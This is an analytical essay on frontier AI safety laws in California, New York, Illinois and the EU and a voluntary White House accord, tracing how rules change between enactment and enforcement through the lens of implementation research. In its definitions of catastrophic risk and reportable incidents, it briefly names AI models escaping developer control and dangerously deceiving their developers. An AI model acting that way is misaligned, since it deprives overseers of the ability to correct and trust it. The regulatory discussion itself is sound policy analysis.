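# What happens to frontier AI safety rules between enactment and enforcement

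## Which rules are at issue, and what comes between passage and enforcement?

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and company commitments meant to limit severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as help with building a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human supervises. Some of these rules bind companies well before anyone can punish a breach. From 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act required companies releasing new general-purpose models there to document each model and, for the most advanced ones, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms. Nobody could fine them for failing to do so until 2 August 2026. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, collected information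 from them and held "technical compliance dialogues" about their practices. The Commission expected little immediate change when its enforcement powers took effect, because the AI Office regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice".

Political scientists who study implementation, meaning what officials and firms do with a policy after its adoption, use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between what a rule requires and what people do in practice. Following that gap means distinguishing the date a rule is adopted (enactment), the date its duties bind (application) and the date someone can first penalise a breach (enforcement). For the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, those dates fell in June 2024, August 2025 and August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson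 Sonsini (2026).

### The laws and the accord

California passed the first American law of this type, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers and concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than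 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53 and much of the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, identifies the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from SB 53, which allows 15 days. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write regulations.

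Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. (Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July according to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, and on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).) The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to hire an outside auditor until 1 January 2028. Dunne notes that no other American jurisdiction imposes this duty. In the engrossed bill, the version that the Senate sent to the House, the duty to publish a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028. Under that version, developers would have to report incidents to Illinois a year before the state required them to put in writing how they handle them.

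The three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute. A safety framework is a document a developer publishes on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same emphasis on published frameworks in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and takes it as a sign of an emerging consensus.

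The EU's AI Act sets providers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a detailed way to show that they meet those duties. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. A company that has not signed must still meet all its duties under the Act.

Unlike all of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned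 a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for some of the promises. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

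| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents and risks from internal use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Document models, adopt a copyright policy, summarise training content; for the most advanced models, also evaluate, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |
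| Enactment | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | July 2026 | 13 June 2024 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Application | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | First deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Enforcement | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 | None |
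| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new state office for disclosure statements | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission, through the AI Office | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |
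| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | "Without undue delay" | None announced |

The EU's maximum fine rises with a provider's turnover once turnover passes €500 million, the point at which 3% exceeds €15 million. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. In California, the maximum for that company is $1 million per violation, the same as for any other large frontier developer, though fines for several violations could add up. An earlier version of SB 53 had set the maximum at $10 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for the bill's last hearing.

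For smaller frontier developers, some American rules on reporting safety incidents have a date of application but, in effect, no date of enforcement. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents (broadly, a catastrophe, a death or injury from stolen model files or lost control, or a model deceiving its own developer in a dangerous way). But the civil penalty applies only to *large* frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold and earns less than $500 million must report incidents, but faces no penalty under that clause if it doesn't. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same structure.

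### Evaluation mandates, reporting duties, safety commitments

Each of these laws combines different kinds of duties. An evaluation mandate requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or otherwise assess its risks. A reporting duty requires the developer to disclose information to the public or an authority. A safety commitment is a promise about the developer's own conduct, such as adding certain safeguards before releasing a model with certain abilities.

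The AI Act directly requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. California's SB 53 requires evaluation only indirectly. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must summarise the assessments it carried out and their results when it releases the model. SB 53 does not specify a test, a method or a pass mark.

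Reporting duties take up much more of the Californian text. Besides reporting incidents and producing a report on each new model, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The safety commitments in the state laws are in the frameworks, and the White House Accord consists almost entirely of such commitments.

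These kinds of rules are worth keeping apart because outsiders can see much more of some than of others. Anyone can check whether a company has a framework on its website. Judging whether the evaluation behind a published summary was serious takes some technical knowledge. Outsiders have nothing to look at when staff never recognised an incident as reportable.

### How a company's own document acquires legal force

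SB 53 turns the voluntary practice of publishing a safety framework into a legal obligation. The legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry norm, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Act requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), incident response and risks from internal use. According to the committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The company chooses the standards and methods, and the law requires it to follow them once it has written them down (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

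The penalty clause then lists failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" among the violations. For example, a company might promise in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before it is released. If the company skips the test, the Attorney General can sue. The same release might not be a violation if the company had promised only to *consider* outside testing. A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

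A developer may also change the document without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Attorney General therefore enforces a standard that the company wrote and can lower.

Bailey argues that legislators should begin by requiring disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53 (Singer and colleagues, 2026), warns that legislators who act before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for it may leave the public exposed. According to the report, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim. If so, the law depends heavily on verification, nearly all of which happens after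 enactment.

### The steps from passage to penalty

Several steps come between a governor's signature and a fine: guidance, staffing, procedures inside the company, reports, audits in some places, and investigation. At each step, someone has discretion over how to interpret the rule or respond to a breach.

Guidance comes first, and states differ a good deal in their power to issue it. New York's new office can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. In California, SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to adopt regulations only to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's. The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of who is covered, but only the Legislature can change them. An earlier draft gave that power to the Attorney General. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues,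 lists coverage, the level of detail in frameworks and the sorting of incident information among the choices California still has to make. With so little formal rulemaking power, the state will presumably make some of these choices through forms, letters and routine practice.

Staffing depends on budgets and hiring decisions. Illinois's engrossed bill would charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, whereas SB 53 has no such fee. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, to support the AI Office. Few people seem to know the subject well. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

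Inside the company, lawyers and safety staff turn the text into procedures. They decide what counts as a "material" change to the framework, when a model differs enough from its predecessor to need a new report, and which passages to black out as trade secrets or for security. They also decide when the reporting period for an incident begins. In California it begins when the developer discovers the incident, and in Illinois when the developer learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry could delay the deadline longer under California's wording.

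In California, a report goes to Cal OES, which must review it and *may* pass it to other state agencies. Cal OES cannot sue. The Attorney General can, but SB 53 gives that office no right to receive the report automatically. New York's office likewise shares reports with its Attorney General at its own discretion. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers report to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General together, so no agency has to forward the report. All three Attorneys General could also learn of a problem in other ways, and SB 53 protects safety staff who go directly to California's.

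Audits add another person's judgement. The company picks the auditor under both the Illinois law and the White House Accord, and SB 53 requires no audit.

The remaining steps are investigation and penalty. In the three states, only the Attorney General can bring a civil action for these penalties and decides whether to do so. The amount depends on how severe the violation was. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, request the withdrawal of a model from the market, and impose the fine itself, all without going to court first. It has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, so it does not have to rely on what providers choose to disclose. The AI Office may use these formal powers when it judges that its dialogues with a provider are insufficient.

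## Why do rules change after they are passed?

Each step between a law's passage and a penalty depends on somebody agreeing to act. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued that needing many such agreements can stop a programme that hardly anyone opposes. They studied a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. The agency would fund a hangar and a terminal, and a company would lease the terminal and expand, creating permanent jobs for minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) notes that the money was available, local participants seemed willing and there was little conflict. Yet after several years, almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky found the causes to be "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to approve the project and then keep agreeing to it.

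### Seventy agreements

The project needed 70 separate agreements. If each had a 95% chance and none affected the others, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.95⁷⁰, or about 2.8%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 49%. For the whole project to have a 90% chance, each agreement would need a chance of about 99.85%.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people who want a programme to succeed don't usually give up after one refusal. If they can ask a second time after each refusal, and the second request also has a 95% chance, the probability of each agreement rises to 99.75% and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 2.8% to 84%. They can also bundle the decisions into ten packages of seven, which gives about a 60% chance of full agreement if each package has a 95% chance. Early agreements may also encourage others to join a project that seems to be succeeding. Another of Bowen's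 tactics is "policy reduction", which means dropping parts of the policy. Cutting the list to 35 agreements raises the chance of getting them all to 17%, but leaves a smaller policy than the legislature passed.

Bowen also pointed out that the same people often deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them reasons to cooperate. Hill and Hupe (2002), in *Implementing Public Policy*, infer from this that game theory may describe implementation better than multiplied probabilities do. Alexander (1989) criticised the original model more harshly, finding no empirical basis for its probabilities and concluding that it fits only one special case. The 2.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often government programmes succeed, but the calculation is still useful for a rule that needs every step to succeed and allows no second try.

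Under California's SB 53, an incident report reaches the Attorney General only if four things happen: an employee notices the incident, the company classifies it as reportable, someone files the report, and Cal OES passes it on. If each step happened 90% of the time, the Attorney General would hear of about 66% of incidents. If whistleblowers independently reported 30% of incidents, the total would rise to about 76%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to give information more than one route, as Illinois does by having developers report to two agencies at once.

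### Designing a law that holds

Most rules take effect in some form, though often not the one on paper. Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation doesn't cover such changes, because its only outcomes are that a programme happens or that it doesn't. Researchers have disagreed about how much a legislature can do about them.

Sabatier and Mazmanian, in *The Conditions of Effective Implementation* (1979), were fairly optimistic. They named five conditions that help a law achieve its objectives. A later version, which Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, set out, has six. A legislature can deal with half of them when it writes the law:

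- clear and consistent objectives;
- a sound theory of how the law's measures will bring about its objectives, with enough legal authority to act on that theory;
- a process that encourages compliance, with few points at which someone can block it, adequate sanctions and incentives, and a sympathetic agency in charge.

The remaining conditions depend mostly on what happens after the law is passed. Officials have to be committed and skilful. Interest groups, legislators and the executive have to keep supporting the law, and social or economic upheaval must not undermine that support or the theory behind the law. Scholars call this approach "top-down" because researchers who use it start with an official decision and study how far people carried it out.

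By 1986, Sabatier could draw on 24 cases, including California's coastal commissions, which protected scenic views more successfully than they gave the public access to beaches. The commissions had all the legal authority they needed to protect views, but to provide access they needed at least six other agencies to cooperate. American air pollution authorities likewise cut car emissions more successfully than they reduced driving, because they understood and controlled more of the factors that affected emissions.

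Sabatier was evaluating a framework he had helped to create, and he advised readers to be sceptical. However, he and Mazmanian had chosen only seven of the cases, and he also admitted that their emphasis on clear and consistent objectives "was a mistake". Very few programmes had such objectives, even after a decade. The great majority pursued several partly conflicting aims.

If the coastal example is a guide, duties that a developer can carry out alone, such as publishing a safety framework, should fare better than those that need Cal OES and the Attorney General to work together. SB 53 also depends on the theory that companies will be more careful once they have to publish their safety practices and follow them. But a company could meet every publication duty without becoming more careful.

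How much a law tries to change also affects how well it is implemented. Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn proposed in 1975 that implementation goes best when a policy requires little change and people agree on its goals. Sabatier reported a different pattern in European higher education. A very modest Swedish reform of university admissions attracted too little commitment to achieve much, while Germany's plan to reorganise its whole system met too much resistance. Britain's Open University, an ambitious project that left other universities largely alone, did better than either. University reforms are a loose guide to AI law, but SB 53 resembles the Swedish reform in that it requires the major developers to do something they were mostly doing already, so inattention may be a bigger danger to it than open resistance.

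### The people who apply the rule

Other researchers argued that Sabatier and Mazmanian were wrong to start with the statute, because top-down studies treat legislators as the main actors and everyone else as an obstacle. Michael Lipsky, who studied front-line public workers such as teachers, wrote that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this "bottom-up" view, the statute is one of many influences on what people do.

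The Swedish scholar Benny Hjern and his colleagues turned the idea into a research method. They began with people dealing with a problem locally, asked about their goals and contacts, and followed those contacts up to national officials. Kenneth Hanf, one of Hjern's collaborators, studied pollution control in the Netherlands from the bottom up and concluded that energy policy and the price of alternative fuels affected companies' efforts more than the government's pollution programmes did. Sabatier conceded that a top-down researcher would have had difficulty reaching that conclusion. In a bottom-up study of frontier AI, researchers would start with the staff who test models, and might find that release dates or customers' demands shape their work more than any statute.

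Rules change partly because legislators, in order to pass a law, often settle on wording that different sides can read differently. The argument then resumes when someone has to apply the law. Hill and Hupe add that politicians may welcome this, because it lets them avoid hard decisions and shift the blame for failure to those who carry out the policy.

Sabatier accepted several of these criticisms, but he thought that the bottom-up researchers failed to ask where people's preferences and powers came from. Most officials in California's coastal commissions favoured environmental protection because the law's framers had divided the power to appoint them between state and local governments with that result in mind. Environmental groups could bring so many air pollution cases partly because the drafters of the 1970 Clean Air Act had worked to give them the right to sue. Interviews with the officials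 and litigants might not reveal either cause. SB 53's protection for safety staff who go to the Attorney General could also work indirectly, by changing what worried employees dare to do.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Those who apply a rule do change it, and the statute influences who they are and what changes they can make without being stopped. How much they change it varies by rule.

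### Ambiguity and conflict

*Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (Richard Matland, 1995) traced this variation to a policy's ambiguity and conflict. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the policy's goals or how to reach them. Conflict is disagreement over those goals and means among the people with a stake in them. Top-down researchers tended to study fairly clear policies and bottom-up researchers more uncertain ones, so Matland was not surprised that they reached different conclusions. Combining the two properties gives four types of implementation, each dominated by a different factor. Frontier AI duties can illustrate all four.

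| Type | Matland's example | What mainly decides the outcome | Frontier AI duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative: low ambiguity, low conflict | Smallpox eradication | Resources | New York's disclosure statement on ownership and contacts |
| Political: low ambiguity, high conflict | Busing pupils to desegregate schools | Power | Giving the European Commission access to a model for testing |
| Experimental: high ambiguity, low conflict | Head Start, the US preschool programme for poor children | Local conditions, including who takes part | Assessing a model for catastrophic risk under SB 53 |
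| Symbolic: high ambiguity, high conflict | Community action agencies, part of the US War on Poverty | Strength of local coalitions | Keeping a company's own promise to withhold a model until it is safe enough |

New York's disclosure statement is almost purely administrative. A developer knows who owns it and whom the state should contact, and has little to gain from disputing either. If statements arrive late or go unread, the most likely cause is a staff shortage.

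A Commission demand for access to a model is also hard to misread. But testing could expose trade secrets or produce evidence for a fine, so a provider may have good reason to resist. The result would then depend on power, meaning whether the Commission is willing to use its penalties and whether the provider is in a position to delay, go to court or keep a product out of Europe. For now this conflict is mostly potential, because the AI Office prefers to begin with dialogue.

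SB 53's requirement to describe and summarise risk assessments belongs in the experimental group because companies choose their own methods. There also seems to be little conflict over the principle, since publishing frameworks was already common practice. Results should therefore vary with each company's staff, tools and available time, even if everyone acts in good faith. A regulator would learn more by comparing companies' methods than by only checking whether each company did what it said it would. The requirement could move out of this group if an assessment threatens a valuable release, because people inside the company would then have a reason to fight over it.

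Matland calls a policy "symbolic" when its goals are vague but stir up strong feelings. The label can mislead, because such policies can still have real effects. A promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are adequate is symbolic in this sense, since the company decides what "adequate" means and waiting may cost it a great deal of money. Whether the company keeps the promise will depend on the relative strength of those who want to wait, perhaps safety staff and some directors, and those who want to release, so two companies with identical promises could easily behave differently.

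Hill and Hupe question how easily policies can be sorted this way, and AI laws support their doubt, because a single duty can fit in two cells. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clear, but it may be unclear whether a model's deception of its developer was dangerous enough to report. A duty can also move between cells. If the Commission set a pass mark for tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, ambiguity would fall, but conflict would probably rise, since each company would then know which of its models would fail. Following the standard advice to write clearer rules may therefore replace disagreement about what a rule means with open opposition to it.

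### Repair or erosion?

Changing a rule after it is passed can be useful. Susan Barrett and Colin Fudge, two British scholars in the bottom-up tradition, argued in 1981 that if implementation means getting something done, then "performance rather than conformance" matters, and compromise is a way to achieve it. A legislature can also make mistakes, and the people applying a rule are often the first to find them.

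This defence of compromise needs a limit, because it could excuse almost anything. Hill and Hupe ask how anyone can tell a compromise that achieved something from one that abandoned the objective, unless they refer to somebody's goals. Matland argued that when a law states its goals explicitly, those goals should be the standard, because the law's designers have democratic authority. Hill and Hupe see no reason why researchers can't use other people's goals instead. But the law's stated aim is a workable starting point for judging a particular change. A departure from the text repairs the law if it serves that aim better than literal compliance would, and erodes the law if it serves that aim worse.

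SB 53's flexible schedule for summaries of risks from internal use lets companies give earlier or later warning of danger than the three-month default would. A company might give earlier warning by reporting each time it began using a much more capable model internally, while reporting once a year would delay the warning.

School desegregation in the United States is a well-known case of a rule eroding. The Supreme Court ordered it "with all deliberate speed", but Southern states used the vagueness of the phrase to justify delay, and many saw no substantial integration until the late 1960s, after further rulings. By contrast, after early evaluations revealed serious deficiencies in federal aid for the education of poor children, the programme's supporters used what they had learned to strengthen the law over the following years. Sabatier notes that observers who had first considered the programme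 a failure judged it more favourably after a decade. Judgements of a frontier AI law after one year should therefore be tentative.

The stated aim is especially important when companies write their own safety frameworks, because a developer can close the implementation gap by lowering the standard. If a company skipped an outside test it had promised and then weakened the promise, its practice would match its text again, but the public would have less protection than first promised unless another safeguard had replaced the test.

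A developer credibly fixing a flawed commitment would use the justification that SB 53 requires to identify the flaw, offer evidence, and explain how the new commitment reduces the same risk at least as well. A change that saves the company time or money may still be an improvement, but it needs stronger evidence than one that takes more time or money.

Some changes advance one aim at the expense of another. Redacting part of a company's framework may keep useful details from thieves, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge the company's precautions. For programmes with several aims, Sabatier suggested asking whether the results on each aim fall within an acceptable range. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve local students and local research while meeting national academic standards. After ten years they were satisfactory on all of these measures, though excellent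 on few. Under Sabatier's test, redactions would count as erosion if they protected every secret but left outsiders unable to check anything.

Even a good fix has a drawback if it stays informal, because officials or companies have replaced a decision that elected legislators made. An amendment lets the legislature accept or reject changes that experience supports. In California, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on SB 53's coverage are a limited way to bring such changes to the legislature.

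## How are rules delayed or rewritten before they apply?

Legislators can change a law before anyone can learn from it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to replace almost all of it. She signed the replacement in March 2026, nine months before its duties begin.

New York governors can change a law before it applies through "chapter amendments". The governor signs the bill the legislature passed, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the negotiated changes (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act, which gave companies and campaigners six months to lobby her.

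### What New York rewrote

The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, made the first cuts before the bill passed. The version Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It would also have protected employees who disclosed serious risks. Both provisions were still in the 3 June version, but the sponsors had removed them by 9 June, three days before passage. Bores's office believed that existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower protections. The sponsors removed the audit requirement so late that *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an alert by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on the act that Hochul signed, still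 listed it among developers' obligations.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Signed, 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
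| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Who receives them | Attorney General | Attorney General and the state homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of computing used in training | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
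| General power to write regulations | None | None | The new office |
| Application | 90 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

On 9 December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the bill with its entire text crossed out and replaced by a near-copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version allowed 15 days to report an incident. The two sides seemed to reach a stalemate, but over the next ten days the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and secured the new office. They also got the bill to require that a developer's framework describe "in detail" how the company "handles" various risks, where Hochul had proposed only how it "approaches" them (City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025)).

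The 72-hour deadline is a smaller gain than it looks, because the final act has a much shorter list of incidents to report. The June text required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, when the theft was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophe follows.

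The change from computing costs to revenue matters most for young companies. City & State notes that many AI developers attract millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing. A company that had spent $300 million training frontier models and earned $20 million a year would have had to meet every requirement in the June text. Under the final act, it must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework, and the main penalty clause doesn't apply to it.

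The maximum penalty fell twice for the developers that spent the most on computing. For a first violation, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing would have faced up to $50 million under the original bill, $10 million under the June text and $1 million under the final text.

In other respects the final act is stricter. It counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, while the June text set the threshold at 100 or more, and it adds the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. Like California's law, it requires large developers to summarize the risks from internal use of their models every three months, but they need the new office's agreement to follow another schedule. They also pay for the office.

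The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it, but she didn't sign the amendment postponing it until 27 March. Going by the wording of the two acts, the stricter original appears to have been in force for about a week.

### Was the bill too vague?

Hochul justified the rewrite in her signing memorandum by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Her criticism was fair, because the June text required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk without defining either word. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) identified open questions about both terms for companies and enforcers. A developer acting in good faith could have released a model and learned only in court that the risk had been unreasonable.

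But the amendment mostly dealt with the vague duties by deleting them. Legislators adopted California's approach of holding each company to its own framework, so the state has no standard of its own for how safe a model must be. They could have kept the ban and either defined an unreasonable risk or given the new office power to define it.

Critics instead linked the rewrite to political fundraising and campaign spending. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the venture capitalist Ron Conway and the industry association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Conway had opposed the bill for months, and a Tech:NYC representative had said publicly that the group wanted it to look more like California's law. Meanwhile, a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums) was running advertisements against Bores, who was standing for Congress.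 One person who had read Hochul's changes told Transformer that "the super PAC scared her" (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*).

That is one anonymous person's guess. Dayen also reported that supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for Hochul. The text of her proposal is firmer evidence of industry influence, since it gave Tech:NYC nearly what it had asked for. Tech:NYC (2025) also made a respectable case for aligning with California, which it said gave companies operating in both states clearer expectations. But alignment didn't require lower protection, since New York could have kept California's definitions and added the ban on unreasonably risky releases, just as it added a faster deadline.

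Gounardes, one of the sponsors, described the result as the strongest law in the country, and Bores, the other sponsor, said it had proved that SB 53 was not a ceiling. Those claims could both be true even if the law was much weaker than the bill they had passed in June.

### Regulations still to come

New York's new office could write regulations that restore some of the lost disclosure, for example by requiring companies to send it their frameworks, or more information after an incident. It has no deadline for doing so.

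Deadlines might not have helped much. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, left regulators to write several hundred rules, many by fixed dates. By July 2013, regulators had missed 172 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, or 62%, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report*. Many of those deadlines had no automatic consequence if missed. New York is less exposed to this kind of delay because developers must publish frameworks and report incidents from January 2027 whether or not the office has written any rules.

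The companies that lobbied over the statute can also lobby over the regulations. American federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before settling the final text. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters wanted with how the rules changed. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence was greater when business submitted a larger share of the comments.

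This correlation can't show that agencies gave in to pressure, since businesses may have sent more useful technical information. New York's office has reason to worry about either possibility, because few companies train frontier models, and they know far more about them than most people who might comment on the other side. If only those companies respond to a proposed regulation, the office will have little information to check their claims about feasibility against.

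### Later dates in Europe

The European Union has postponed some duties and tried to postpone others. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws. Its main effect on the AI Act would be to delay rules due in August 2026 for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The rules would instead apply once supporting standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

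The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and enforcement of those duties began on schedule. One difference is that providers of these models already had the Code of Practice, while companies building high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards.

The original act gives providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The practical argument for this delay is that a company can't easily reconstruct records it never kept. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts that a provider may lack some information about past training, and does not expect it to retrain an old model where that would be impossible or disproportionate, if it discloses and justifies the gap.

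A model released in July 2025 gets two more years to comply than one released a month later, even if the two are equally dangerous. Frontier developers replace their models quickly, so many of the older ones may be out of use before the deadline and never have to comply.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress could also override American state laws. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI rules failed to get one into the annual defence bill. On 11 December that year, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

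An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. DWT set out two arguments the administration might bring against the RAISE Act. One is that making a company publish a safety framework violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. The other is that New York would in effect be deciding how a company manages a model everywhere, which could interfere with commerce between states. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and MultiState thinks this limit could help protect it from the second argument.

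An earlier draft of the order criticised SB 53, but the final version left the criticism out, which suggests that its drafters had mixed feelings about transparency laws. DLA Piper noted the change and thought the California and New York laws might even influence a federal one. In March 2026, however, Trump's National Policy Framework for AI called for displacing state laws, including those that regulate "AI development", a description that could easily cover both states' laws.

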